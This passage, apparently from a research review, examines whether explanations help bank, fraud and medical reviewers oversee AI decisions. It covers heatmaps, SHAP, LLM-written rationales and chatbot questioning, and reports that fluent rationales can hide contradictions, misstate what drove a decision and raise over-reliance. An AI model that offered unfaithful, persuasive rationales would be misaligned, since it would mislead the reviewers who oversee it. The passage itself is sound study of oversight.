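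The evidence that specificity mattered is weaker than the researchers suggest. Their main test gives a weight of +1 to the human specialist with a brief explanation, −1 to the AI with a brief explanation, and 0 to both groups with the specific one, so it shows only that auditors preferred the human when explanations were brief. The p-values are 0.10 for the rise in reliance on the AI and 0.13 for the fall in reliance on the human. Both are one-sided, meaning they count only differences in the predicted direction, and two-sided values would be about twice as high. The pattern is plausible, but a repeat with another 98 auditors could easily produce a different one.

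The case also has no correct answer, since nobody can know how much people in an invented economy will drive. A larger adjustment therefore shows that auditors relied more on the AI, but not whether they were right to. Still, if the result holds, an explanation's effect on reliance depends on what people assumed about the source beforehand, and an explanation may make them more critical of an adviser they would otherwise have believed.

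### Why heatmaps helped factory workers

Some professionals do much better with explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested 48 workers at a Siemens electronics factory, who looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards, and 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Each participant was randomly assigned to see either the AI's score from 0 to 100 alone, or the score with a heatmap colouring the parts of the picture that influenced it most.

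| | Workers, score only | Workers, heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Seconds per picture | 5.0 | 4.9 | 10.7 | 10.3 |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that people caught and the share of good items that they passed.)

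The factory workers followed more of the AI's correct outputs and overruled more of its wrong ones, without taking longer. A bank would want both improvements. Radiologists also became more accurate overall, but only because they followed more correct outputs. They overruled fewer wrong ones and detected lesions no more often than before.

This difference could arise because the workers can check the explanation by eye. A worker can compare the spot highlighted by the heatmap with a picture of a faultless circuit board and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist can look at the highlighted area too, but a faint shadow on a lung may remain ambiguous however long she studies it. If she can't settle the question herself, the heatmap may just make her more likely to believe the AI.

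A fraud analyst is in a worse position. If SHAP highlights a shipping address that differs from the billing address, she can confirm the mismatch, but this doesn't tell her whether the buyer is a thief or is sending a gift. The lay people who judged loans had the same difficulty. Customers in the FCA's experiment caught wrong entries in the file, the nearest financial equivalent of a missing component, more than 92% of the time.

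Two other findings fit this account. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of it, and heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as for the professionals. That makes sense if the check needs little more than good eyesight. The fraud analysts, who had found feature attributions of limited use, asked for explanations they could verify against other data.

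But the two tasks also differed in the AI's accuracy, which was much higher in the factory than on the X-rays. Heatmaps may also work mainly by helping people find small objects, which would be useful even if nobody used them to check the AI. Lists of inputs help less with searching, since a loan application has only a few dozen facts.

The figures on wrong outputs also come from very few pictures. Judging by its published accuracy, the AI misjudged five of the 200 circuit boards and five of the 50 X-rays, and everyone in each study saw the same pictures. The circuit-board error rate of one in 40 is more realistic than the four in 12 in the peer-to-peer loan pilot, but results from five boards may not hold for other defects.

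A more direct test of this account would separate errors that an explanation can expose from those it can't, as in the hypothetical experiment with loan officers.

### What banks and supervisors want explanations for

Banks and supervisors often want explanations for purposes other than catching the AI's errors. Kuiper and colleagues interviewed staff at two Dutch supervisory authorities and the three banks. They listed ten kinds of information about an AI system, from the reasons for a particular outcome to the people accountable for it. The supervisors wanted all ten for consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering. The banks mostly thought supervisors needed only some of them. In each of the three areas, one bank said the reasons for a particular outcome were not relevant to supervisors.

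One supervisor argued that a bank that can't explain its system, internally and to the authority, is not managing its risks properly. A bank could meet that standard with good documentation and a model its developers understand, even if explanations never helped a reviewer catch a mistake.

*Trade-offs in Financial AI*, a 2025 preprint by Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, draws on interviews with 20 finance professionals, including developers, executives and regulators. The interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as essential, and saw a system that lacked either as a liability, however transparent it was. Speed and cost determined whether a system was practical. Ease of understanding affected whether people would adopt a system and could defend its decisions.

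The explanations in the 2022 fraud test made analysts more confident and more satisfied with their information. But real explanations added about 12 seconds per alert on average, or 34 hours for every 10,000 alerts, without measurably reducing losses. The extra confidence is also a risk if a manager takes it as a sign that the checking has improved.

In money-laundering review, explanations may also help analysts decide where to start an investigation. Analysts at one of the Dutch banks use them this way and don't usually assess the quality of the model's output, which is the job of separate quality-assurance staff. A fair test would measure whether explanations help analysts find more suspicious activity or find it sooner, but none of the experiments in this section did that with money-laundering alerts.

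One bank deliberately withholds explanations from its mortgage staff. They see a traffic-light colour for each application, although the model behind it is a fairly simple formula with about ten variables. The bank fears that staff who knew how the formula worked could game it, for instance by adjusting an application until the light turned green. Participants in these experiments had no customers to please and no sales targets, so they had no reason to game the model.

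## Field experiments and records from working lenders

When a lender lets researchers experiment on its own loan process, the applicants want the money, trained staff assess them, and the algorithm's errors are real and occur at their natural rate. Some borrowers later default, so researchers can measure how much money the decisions cost the lender. (Chan's online participants also decided on real loans, but they were not loan officers.) The data are incomplete, however, because a lender never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

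### Lenders see repayment only on the loans they grant

Suppose 150 people apply for loans of the same size. The algorithm approves 100 of them, ten of whom would default, and rejects the other 50. The lender earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 4 on each default, so it should lend whenever the risk of default is below 20%.

One reviewer overrides 20 of the approvals, while another leaves the approvals alone and overrides 20 of the rejections. In each group of 20, three applicants (15%) default or would have defaulted if they had received a loan. Lending was the right decision at that risk, so the first reviewer was wrong to override and the second was right.

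| | Loans granted | Defaults | Default rate | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the algorithm | 100 | 10 | 10% | 50 |
| Reject 20 applicants it approved | 80 | 7 | 8.75% | 45 |
| Approve 20 applicants it rejected | 120 | 13 | 10.8% | 55 |

The first reviewer lowered the default rate but lost the lender 5 units, while the second raised the default rate and earned it 5. A bank that ranks its staff by defaults would mistakenly reward the first reviewer. It could not discover the mistake from its records, because they don't show that 17 of the applicants she turned away would have repaid.

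To learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, a lender can grant every loan for a while, whatever the reviewer decides, but it then has to pay for the extra defaults. Researchers can also use old loans with known outcomes. This is cheaper, but those loans exclude applicants who were rejected at the time, whom a good reviewer might have approved.

A third method is to assign applications to the different processes at random and compare profit per applicant. Rejected applicants earn the lender nothing whether or not they would have repaid, so researchers don't have to guess what they would have done. In the table, this measure ranks the three policies correctly, at 0.33, 0.30 and 0.37 units. However, it doesn't show which applicants the lender wrongly rejected, which researchers need to know to study fairness.

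### Explanations with a thin file and with a full one

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran the field experiment that bears most directly on explanations, at a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information the company's evaluators had about each applicant, whether the evaluators worked with a machine, and whether they saw an explanation of its output. Because the researchers set these conditions, the effect of explanations found by comparing them doesn't depend on which evaluators happened to like explanations.

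Evaluators significantly reduced the default rate compared with machine-only decisions when they had both explanations and a lot of information. Those who had a lot of information but no explanations, or explanations but little information, did not improve on the machine's results.

This is one of the few results in which an explanation helped people improve on an AI that was already good. An example shows why the improvement might require both an explanation and a fuller file. Suppose the explanation gives a recent change of address as the main reason for a rejection. An evaluator with a thin file can only ask herself whether moving house is a bad sign. With a fuller file, she may notice that the applicant started a better-paid job in the same month, which makes the move look like good news. Without the explanation, she would have had no particular reason to connect those two facts in a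 long file.

Lu and Zhang describe a similar pattern in their data, in which evaluators connected features they had just noticed with others they had overlooked, and the combination could correct the machine's mistake. They call this "active rethinking" and link it to dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, intuitive judgement from slow, deliberate reasoning. On this account, a demanding file and an explanation together lead people to reason more deliberately.

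The rethinking account is plausible but less secure than the main result, because the researchers controlled the information and the explanations but inferred the rethinking from a three-step analysis of the data. The fall in defaults also needs careful interpretation, since the first reviewer in the table lowered the default rate too. Lu and Zhang report that predictions also became more accurate, which counts against the idea that evaluators simply turned more people away.

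In a plain-language summary of the study, Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and having people re-examine cases whose features form no consistent pattern. Many firms do the reverse. At the online retailer, for example, fraud analysts review the payments with middling scores. There is a good argument for Lu and Zhang's approach, because the decision hardly matters in a borderline case if the machine's estimate is right. For an applicant exactly at the 20% cut-off, the expected profit from lending is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as from refusing. A reviewer can add much more in cases where the machine assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, provided she has some way to find them.

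### Smaller gender gaps

The combination of full files and explanations also shrank gender gaps in the evaluators' decisions. Those gaps may have favoured women rather than men. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's overview of his research, describes a separate study by Hu, Huang, Li and Lu, which found that microloan evaluators favoured women. This was partly preference, because evaluators were more willing to lend to a woman than to an equally risky man, and partly belief, because they misjudged how risky men and women were.

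That study fitted a statistical model to the evaluators' repeated decisions, rather than running an experiment, and simulated what would have happened without each bias. In the simulations, removing either bias made lending fairer and raised the platform's profits. If the evaluators in Lu and Zhang's experiment had similar biases, a smaller gap would mean fewer risky loans to women or more sound loans to men.

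AI assistance doesn't always narrow such gaps. Jung, an economist at the University of Illinois, found that loan officers with help from generative AI were more likely to follow suggestions to approve low-quality loans when the applicant had a male name. Jung also tested performance pay, which led officers to put more effort into screening and eliminated the bias. The results may differ from those of the microloan study because its evaluators had something to check the advice against, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

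### Disagreeing at the right time

Human review can improve on an algorithm's decisions only when the evaluator overrides them. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on such overrides in loan applications. The experiment varied whether evaluators had limited or rich information and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. Evaluators first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision.

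*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview by the editors of the journal issue, reports that people working with the algorithm made better final decisions than people alone or the algorithm alone in all four conditions. It also reports that showing the algorithm's rationale reduced the benefit of collaboration when the file contained limited information and increased it when the information was rich.

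Lu told ASU News that showing the rationale made evaluators' overrides more selective without substantially increasing how often they disagreed. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that evaluators override ten of every 100 recommendations with or without the rationale. Without it, five overrides correct a mistake and five introduce one, so there is no net gain. With it, seven correct a mistake and three introduce one, a net gain of four. The agreement rate is 90% in both cases, so researchers who measured only reliance would find no effect.

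According to Lu, the algorithm was already highly accurate, and the gains came from a fairly small set of cases. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too much made decisions worse. The gains were mainly fewer wrongful rejections, without a significant rise in risky approvals.

Researchers have to know that a rejected applicant would have repaid before they can count the rejection as wrongful. The result therefore depends on loans that the company granted regardless of what the evaluators said, or on estimates of whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Estimates would be a weaker basis, because they rely on the same kind of prediction that the evaluators were supposed to correct.

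### How an inconsistent rationale works as a warning

Wang and colleagues found that evaluators were most useful when they responded to "algorithm self-contradiction", a rationale whose parts don't fit together. For example, the algorithm might recommend rejection when most of the factors it highlights favour the applicant, or treat steady employment as a strength and a long time with one employer as a weakness. These contradictions led evaluators to disagree with the algorithm more often and helped them to disagree when it was wrong.

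The rationale can be a warning without containing any new fact about the applicant. A model may produce a muddled set of reasons when the applicant is unlike those it learned from, or when strong factors pull in opposite directions, and its predictions are probably less reliable in both situations. Suppose the algorithm is wrong in ten cases out of 100. Four of the ten wrong recommendations come with an inconsistent rationale, and so do nine of the 90 right ones. The chance of an error is then

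with an inconsistent rationale: 4 ÷ (4 + 9) = 31%

with a consistent one: 6 ÷ (6 + 81) = 7%

Errors are more than four times as likely in the inconsistent cases, but the algorithm is still right in most of them. An evaluator who overrode all 13 would correct four mistakes and introduce nine. Evaluators need to treat an inconsistency as a reason to check the file, and the file needs to contain enough information to show whether the algorithm is wrong.

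This could explain why the rationale helped only when information was rich. With a thin file, the evaluator notices that something is odd but cannot find out what. If she overrides the AI anyway, she will usually be wrong. This is an interpretation, but it agrees with what Lu and Zhang found about explanations and thin files.

The researchers decided who saw the rationale, so they could reliably estimate its overall effect. The effect of contradictory reasons is harder to isolate, because the researchers did not choose which applications produced them, and those applications may be unusual in other ways that evaluators noticed for themselves. The best test is to compare evaluators' decisions on the same contradictory cases with the rationale shown and hidden. If evaluators correctly override the AI only when they can see the contradiction, the contradiction alerted them.

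The experiment also found that differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not to better results. This complicates the common argument that people and algorithms complement each other because they reach decisions differently. A reviewer with her own way of judging applicants will often disagree with the model, and much of the time the model will be right.

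### Whether the two experiments are independent

The two field experiments that agree on when explanations help may not be independent. They share two authors, Lu and Zhang, and both test different amounts of information with and without an explanation. *The Power of Disagreement* lists the other paper in its references, but that doesn't establish whether they used the same company or the same loan applications. Until this is known, it is safer to treat them as one body of evidence, possibly from one lender.

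They also differ on a point that matters:

| Evaluators had | Lu and Zhang | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Little information, with explanation | No gain over the machine | Some gain, but less than without the explanation |
| Much information, no explanation | No gain over the machine | Some gain |
| Much information, with explanation | Fewer defaults than the machine | More gain than without the explanation |

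The difference may come from how each paper measures success. Lu and Zhang's main result is about the default rate, while Wang and colleagues count correct approvals and correct denials. In the example of the 150 applicants, the reviewer who saved 17 good borrowers from rejection would do well on Wang and colleagues' measure but badly on the default rate. If the evaluators mostly corrected wrongful rejections, as Lu says, an analysis of defaults could easily have missed some of the benefit.

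Balakrishnan and colleagues found a related pattern in three experiments on forecasting demand, according to the journal editors' summary. People combined their own prediction with an algorithm's using much the same weights every time, whether or not they knew something the algorithm didn't. Suppose an evaluator's own information points to a 10% risk and the algorithm gives 40%. With a fixed weight of one half, she settles on 25%, even when her information is decisive and she should stay at 10%. Telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could see whether the prediction already included their own information. This explanation is much simpler than SHAP, and a bank could give it once in a training session.

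### Changing the evaluators' instructions and the applicants' essays

In her overview, Lu describes two further field experiments in microlending, with Ware, Raghu and Shao, that used prompts to change how evaluators approached the job. In one, evaluators who were prompted to consider the applicant's perspective and circumstances deliberated more and decided more accurately. In the other, evaluators received a prompt stating that they were the primary authority and that the AI was there to assist. They processed the information more deeply and felt more responsible. Lu reports no loss in the quality of their decisions but doesn't claim an improvement, so a lender that wants fewer mistakes has more reason to try the first approach. Both papers are still under review.

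The value of a detailed loan file also depends on whether applicants can fake it. Dhillon, Gao, Zhang and Lu had 59 professional evaluators assess 1,000 microloan applications and varied the share written with a language model from none to 75%. When the share was between 15% and 30%, more qualified borrowers got loans and defaults did not change. At 60% to 75%, the applications were so alike that evaluators found it harder to tell good borrowers from bad. They put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve loans, and the loan portfolio performed worse.

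If this result holds up, it limits how long the microloan findings will stay useful. An explanation helped when evaluators had plenty of other information to compare it with, but written statements that all sound equally sincere make a file longer without adding much that anyone can check.

### A slider for the lender's own judgement

The following studies varied how much say people had but did not vary explanations, so they cannot show whether explanations help an overseer. They do show when an overseer has something useful to add.

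In *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with Credit2B, a company that rates business customers for suppliers. A supplier that ships goods and waits for payment is in effect making a loan. Credit2B uses a neural network to predict whether each customer will pay late, and turns the prediction into a credit score and a recommended credit line. The sample included 428 suppliers and nearly 500,000 customers.

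The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider on the website, set to the recommended credit line, and invited them to move it to reflect their expertise and private information. The other lenders saw the same scores and recommendations without the slider, but could still depart from the recommendation. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine.

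Costello and colleagues estimate the effect by combining this random assignment with a difference in differences. Suppose the average deviation rises from 20% to 26% among lenders with the slider, and from 20% to 22% among the others. The estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points, because the change in the second group shows what would have happened without the slider. The analysis also compares how different lenders treated the same customer at the same time, so changes in a customer's own circumstances cannot produce the result.

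Lenders used the slider, and their deviation from the recommended credit lines grew by 18% more than the control group's. They did not lend more in total, and their increases were much larger on average than their cuts. This implies that a typical lender cut many customers' credit lines slightly in order to raise a few by much more.

The lenders with the slider had better-performing customers, judged by later payments and credit scores. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from very opaque firms, which are private companies with no public financial statements or social media presence. For private firms with social media accounts, which earlier research would also have classed as opaque, lenders with and without the slider did equally well. The model had apparently learned from sources that lenders once had to check themselves.

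Lenders also made large adjustments when several suppliers were competing for the same customer. In these cases, the slider group took on worse credit risks than the control group but received more orders afterwards. The suppliers may have taken these risks deliberately to win orders, since a model that predicts late payment doesn't account for future sales.

The missing-outcome problem is milder here than in ordinary lending. A supplier that halves a customer's credit line can still see whether he pays, while a bank that rejects an applicant sees nothing further. Other features of the experiment call for caution. Later credit scores come from the same kind of model that the lenders were correcting, so the payment records are the stronger evidence. The experiment was also fairly short, and the researchers could not observe what incentives the individual lenders had. (Costello sits on Credit2B's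 advisory board, which the paper discloses.)

### Advice with a banker's approval

A person who reviews an AI's output can also change how others respond to it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

In the first stage, a machine learning model produced investment advice, and bankers reviewed it and made the final decision. They changed the type of advice significantly, but its average quality stayed about the same. Their corrections and new mistakes seem to have roughly cancelled out.

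In the second stage, customers visiting a branch received €100 to invest in each loan on offer, with a chance that the bank would carry out their decision. They read seven facts about each loan, such as its purpose and the borrower's income, assessed the risk and made a first choice. A random draw then determined whether their advice came from the AI, from a banker working with the AI, or from the same banker-and-AI process with a label that mentioned only the banker. After seeing the advice, customers chose again.

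Customers followed advice from the banker and the AI together more closely than advice from the AI alone, especially for risky loans, and this left them better off. Mentioning the AI's part in the banker's advice on the label made no significant difference.

The random assignment identifies the combined effect of changing the advice's source and its content, because the first group saw the AI's own advice and the second saw advice that bankers had amended. The comparison between the two labels is less confounded, because the advice behind them came from the same process. It suggests that customers were not reasoning that a banker and an AI catch each other's errors. In an additional online experiment, people preferred the banker's involvement mainly because it made them feel more comfortable with the advice.

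For regulators, this effect carries a risk as well as a benefit. The customers gained because the advice was good, but a banker's approval would presumably make them follow bad advice more readily too. A human reviewer who catches few errors may still make customers less watchful.

The journal editors describe another study of customers, by Bianchi and Brière, using records from an investment firm's robo-adviser. The system alerts investors when their portfolio drifts too far from its target, and they can accept the suggested trade or ignore it. Leaving the choice to investors cost very little compared with making every trade automatically. The study had no random assignment, but it had one advantage over studies of loans. Researchers can work out what an investor's other choice would have earned, because market prices are visible whether or not the investor trades.

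### Car loans with and without a human underwriter

Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, used a randomised experiment in car lending to compare underwriting by an algorithm alone with the usual human process. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% higher profits and had 6.8% lower default rates. If the 6.8% is a relative difference, a default rate of 20% under human underwriters would fall to about 18.6% under the algorithm.

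The random assignment rules out easier customers as the reason for the algorithm's lower default rate. Its higher profits also make overly strict lending an unlikely reason, although profit on the loans granted is not the same as profit per applicant.

Human underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The 2020 version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that the algorithm's advantage came mainly from complex loans and from those with the most scope for conflicts of interest, where an underwriter may gain from a loan that is bad for the lender. The researchers conclude that the algorithm handled complexity better and was not subject to these conflicts.

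A difference in tasks may explain why the finding about complexity seems to contradict the microloan experiments, where people contributed most when they had the most information. The car underwriters made the whole decision themselves, while the microloan evaluators corrected a machine's decisions. A person may be poor at weighing 50 facts but still good at noticing one that shows the result is wrong. The car-loan experiment had no arm in which underwriters reviewed the algorithm's decisions, so it did not measure how well they would have overseen it.

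### Records from lenders that changed their systems

Most lenders never run an experiment, but they do change their systems, and researchers can study the records. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a 2026 study, uses data from a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. According to a slide presentation of the study, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, the company's staff made all the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long, and loan officers have made the decisions. They can approve applicants the AI rejected.

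Comparing defaults before and after mid-2023 would not isolate the officers' contribution, because the company's borrowers and prices changed at the same time as its decision process. The company brought the officers back partly to reach new kinds of clients, for whom informal knowledge may matter more, and partly in response to a government cap on interest rates.

The study avoids this by looking only at loans approved in 2024 and comparing the officers' decisions with the AI's recommendations. This works reasonably well for applicants whom officers approved against the AI's advice, since the company can see whether they repaid. But it leaves out everyone whom officers turned down against the AI's advice. In the example of the 150 applicants, the study could evaluate the second reviewer but could not detect the first one's mistakes.

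When a loan officer changes the terms an AI recommends, nobody can judge the value of the change directly from the outcome, because the terms themselves affect repayment. If the AI recommends a large loan, the officer grants half the amount, and the borrower repays it, that borrower might have defaulted on the full sum, or might have repaid that too and paid the lender twice the interest.

*Does FinTech reduce human biases?* (2025) examines a Chinese company that lends against the value of borrowers' cars. The company first gave its loan officers a credit score as advice. Later, the algorithm made the decision and officers could override it. Under the first system, officers lent different amounts to local and non-local borrowers against cars of the same value. The second system substantially reduced this gap.

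The default records help show that the gap was a bias. If officers had lent less to outsiders because outsiders were riskier, treating the two groups more alike should have made their default rates diverge further, but it did not. The evidence still comes from a change over time rather than random assignment, so anything else that changed at the company in the same period could have contributed.

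Officers could override the algorithm under the new system, but they made only modest adjustments. An officer reviewing an algorithm's decision only has to choose whether to object, instead of making her own decision with a score as advice. Officers may have objected rarely because the algorithm's decisions were good, or because they had stopped looking for reasons to change them. A lender may want to keep its officers in either case, since someone has to deal with applicants whose circumstances don't fit the form and take over when the automated process fails, and default rates don't measure that work.

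## Experiments with explanations written by language models

A feature attribution might count steady employment in a loan applicant's favour but eight years with one employer against him. Contradictions of this kind alerted loan evaluators in the field experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu. On a bar chart, the two factors look odd side by side. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might explain them like this: "Although he is in steady work, eight years in one post suggest that he would struggle to find another." The sentence reports both factors correctly, but it makes them seem consistent and so hides the contradiction that would have led an evaluator to recheck the file.

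*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls an explanation plausible if it makes sense to a reader, useful if it helps her do her job, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Fluent writing makes a rationale more plausible but not more faithful, so the rationale may not describe what produced the decision, even when the reviewer can ask questions about it in a chat window.

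### Where the reasons come from

A bank can calculate SHAP attributions for its credit model and have a language model put them into words. Because the attributions exist separately from the text, the bank can check the text against them. Alternatively, a language model can recommend rejecting an applicant and write the reasons itself. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that the recommendation and the reasons then come from the same process of generating probable text. They regard such reasons as a plausible story that fits the recommendation, not as a view of the model's inner workings.

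Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested how well language models explain a separate credit model. They trained two credit models on 39,239 Lending Club loans. The first, a logistic regression, adds up the weighted features of a loan. The second, XGBoost, combines many decision trees and can pick up interactions between features. For each loan, they ranked the features by their contribution to the prediction, using the regression's weights for the first model and SHAP for the second. They then compared these rankings with rankings from three commercial language models.

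For example, suppose the three features that mattered most for an applicant were missed payments, debt and time in his job. If the language model lists missed payments, income and the purpose of the loan, one of its three features matches.

When the prompt contained the correct feature ranking, the language models almost always returned the right set of top features. When they had to infer the ranking, their top features were generally a poor match. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the match for the logistic regression but not consistently for XGBoost. Geng and colleagues conclude that a lender can use language models to present attributions but should not use them to calculate attributions.

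The language models did well at presentation, but the test was easy because they had to return a ranked list under strict instructions. A paragraph leaves much more room for invention. A language model could correctly name missed payments but add that the applicant missed them after being made redundant, which was not an input to the credit model. Comparing top features would not catch this, or a rationale that named the right feature but got the direction of its effect wrong.

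An unfaithful rationale can lead the reviewer to check the wrong fact. Suppose the AI rejected an applicant because of another man's missed payments, but the rationale cites the applicant's debts instead. A careful reviewer looks up the debts, finds the figure correct and accepts the rejection.

When a language model justifies its own recommendation, a bank has no separate ranking to compare with the text, but it can remove a fact that the rationale cites and see whether the recommendation changes. If the rationale cites missed payments, for example, and the model still recommends rejection without them, they were probably not decisive, although a second reason could have been enough by itself. Either way, a reviewer may find the rationale useful if it points her to a fact she can verify.

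### Asking a chatbot about a loan

He and colleagues tested whether people oversee loan decisions better when they can question the explanation. Participants judged ten applications, first alone and then with the AI's prediction, which was wrong for three of the ten. The control group saw only the prediction. A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out different applicant details. A third group reached the same five explanations through a chat in which they chose questions by clicking buttons. A fourth had a version of this chat that steered them towards the three features they had named as most important in their first judgement.

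A fifth group could type any question. GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, answered by choosing a suitable explanation of another model's output and putting it into words.

| | Prediction only | Dashboard | Button chat | Steered chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 | 61 | 62 | 61 | 61 |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
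| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

All four groups given explanations agreed with the AI significantly more often than the control group did, and abandoned significantly more of their own correct answers. Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.059). Nobody's average reached 70%, the score they would have got by accepting every prediction.

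The table doesn't show over-reliance directly, but the averages imply it. With three wrong predictions in ten,

wrong predictions accepted = (decisions that agree with the AI − correct decisions + 3) ÷ 2

For the control group, this gives (7.4 − 6.2 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2.1 out of 3, or 70%. The same calculation gives 85% for the dashboard, 87% for the button chat, 85% for the steered chat and 93% for the GPT-4 chat.

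The averages also imply that participants with explanations could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones. Those with the dashboard rejected about 15% of the wrong predictions and 14% of the right ones. Those with the GPT-4 chat rejected 7% of the wrong ones and 13% of the right ones. The control group did only slightly better, rejecting 30% and 24%, so the explanations mainly made people more likely to accept predictions.

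He and colleagues found no significant difference between the chat and dashboard groups on any measure of understanding or trust, although they write in their abstract that the chat can improve both compared with the dashboard. People with explanations rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than the control group did.

The researchers also compared the features that participants considered most important with the SHAP ranking. The GPT-4 group's choices matched the ranking significantly less well than those of the other groups with explanations. A language model can report attributions accurately and still leave readers with a poorer idea of which features matter most, perhaps because a bar chart shows this at a glance.

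Making the chat more fluent seems to have increased over-reliance, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Relative self-reliance was significantly lower with the GPT-4 chat than with the dashboard (11% versus 29%), but not than with the button chat. The measure used at most three wrong predictions per person. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group later, outside their registered plan, so participants were not randomly assigned between it and the other groups.

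The researchers attribute the over-reliance to an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand something. Participants who reported more understanding agreed with the AI more and kept fewer of their own right answers. But this is a correlation, and tiredness could explain part of the result. Participants earned £4, plus 5p for each correct decision, for a task that the researchers expected to take half an hour, but the GPT-4 group took an hour. By the eighth application, some of them may have accepted the AI's answer because they wanted to finish. If so, acceptance should have risen from the first case to the last, which the researchers could check because each participant saw the cases in a random order.

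Being able to ask questions is also a weaker safeguard than it seems if the answers come from the system under review. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted false statements in a chatbot's answers and recorded every click, scroll and keystroke of 77 people who used it for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. Some of those who relied on it most hesitated over a false answer and asked a follow-up question, but then accepted the answer. A loan officer who asks the chatbot whether the missed payments are really the applicant's still has to open the credit file to check.

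Lukassen and colleagues tested written explanations on language models instead of people. They found that the explanations raised the models' confidence without improving their accuracy on any of five tasks. Placebo text raised confidence too. In one task, the explanations made the models worse at noticing that a prediction was unreliable. If people responded the same way, a chat with no real information about the applicant would make them as confident as the GPT-4 chat did. The study by He and colleagues had no placebo chat, so it could not test this.

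### Reasons for the model's own recommendation

The best-known experiment with explanations written by a language model involved screening proposals, not loans or transactions. Lane and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. Their 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 entries to a health competition should advance to the next round. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. Some screeners worked without AI, some saw only the recommendation, and some also saw a written rationale for it.

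The rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective criteria, which a screener can check against the facts. On subjective criteria, which depend on personal judgement, screeners who saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often than those who didn't. The rationale affected experts as much as other screeners.

This fits the explanation that heatmaps helped factory workers more than radiologists because radiologists often couldn't determine the right answer themselves. Much of lending falls between these two cases, since a reviewer can verify that an applicant missed two payments but has to judge how much they matter.

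More compliance did not lead to better decisions. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), reports that screeners made better decisions with AI than without it, but that the rationales added no further improvement. The rationales may also have led screeners to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

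In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the trade journalist Wright (2026) describes a 2026 version that makes a stronger case against explanations. She quotes it as finding that only recommendations without rationales improved decisions, and that rationales suppressed "productive overrides". Screeners who saw rationales were especially likely to follow mistaken recommendations to reject. This is the most important claim for anyone who relies on human oversight, but this report relies on secondary accounts of it. The 2026 results also differ from those in the earlier version, in which both groups with AI did better than the group without it.

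*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a blog post by the consultancy Okoone about the same study, reports about 75% agreement with GPT-4 in both AI groups and 54% among screeners who never saw its recommendations. If those figures are right, rationales hardly changed how often people agreed overall and must instead have changed which recommendations they rejected.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* reports a seemingly contrary finding. Screeners who clicked more while viewing a recommendation to fail an entry on objective criteria overrode it more often, particularly when they were given a rationale. But the researchers did not assign people to click more, and some screeners may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation. More overrides also do not necessarily mean better decisions.

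In this experiment, a screener's decision counted as correct if it matched the judgement of a panel of four experts. As with rejected loan applicants, nobody knows whether the rejected projects would have succeeded. If the panel shared some of the screeners' tastes, it may also have undervalued unusual entries.

The tendency to reject would mean turning away more good customers in lending and blocking more honest payments in fraud review. In fraud review, it might also stop more fraud if analysts now approve too many payments. According to Okoone, the researchers suggest that written explanations might suit fraud and compliance work for this reason, but their experiment did not test this.

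There are signs of the same problem in medicine. DHInsights (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which family doctors and lay people judged pictures of skin lesions with either an AI prediction alone or a prediction with explanations, some written by a language model. The study found that explanations may do more harm than good in some situations.

### Reviewing a chain of actions

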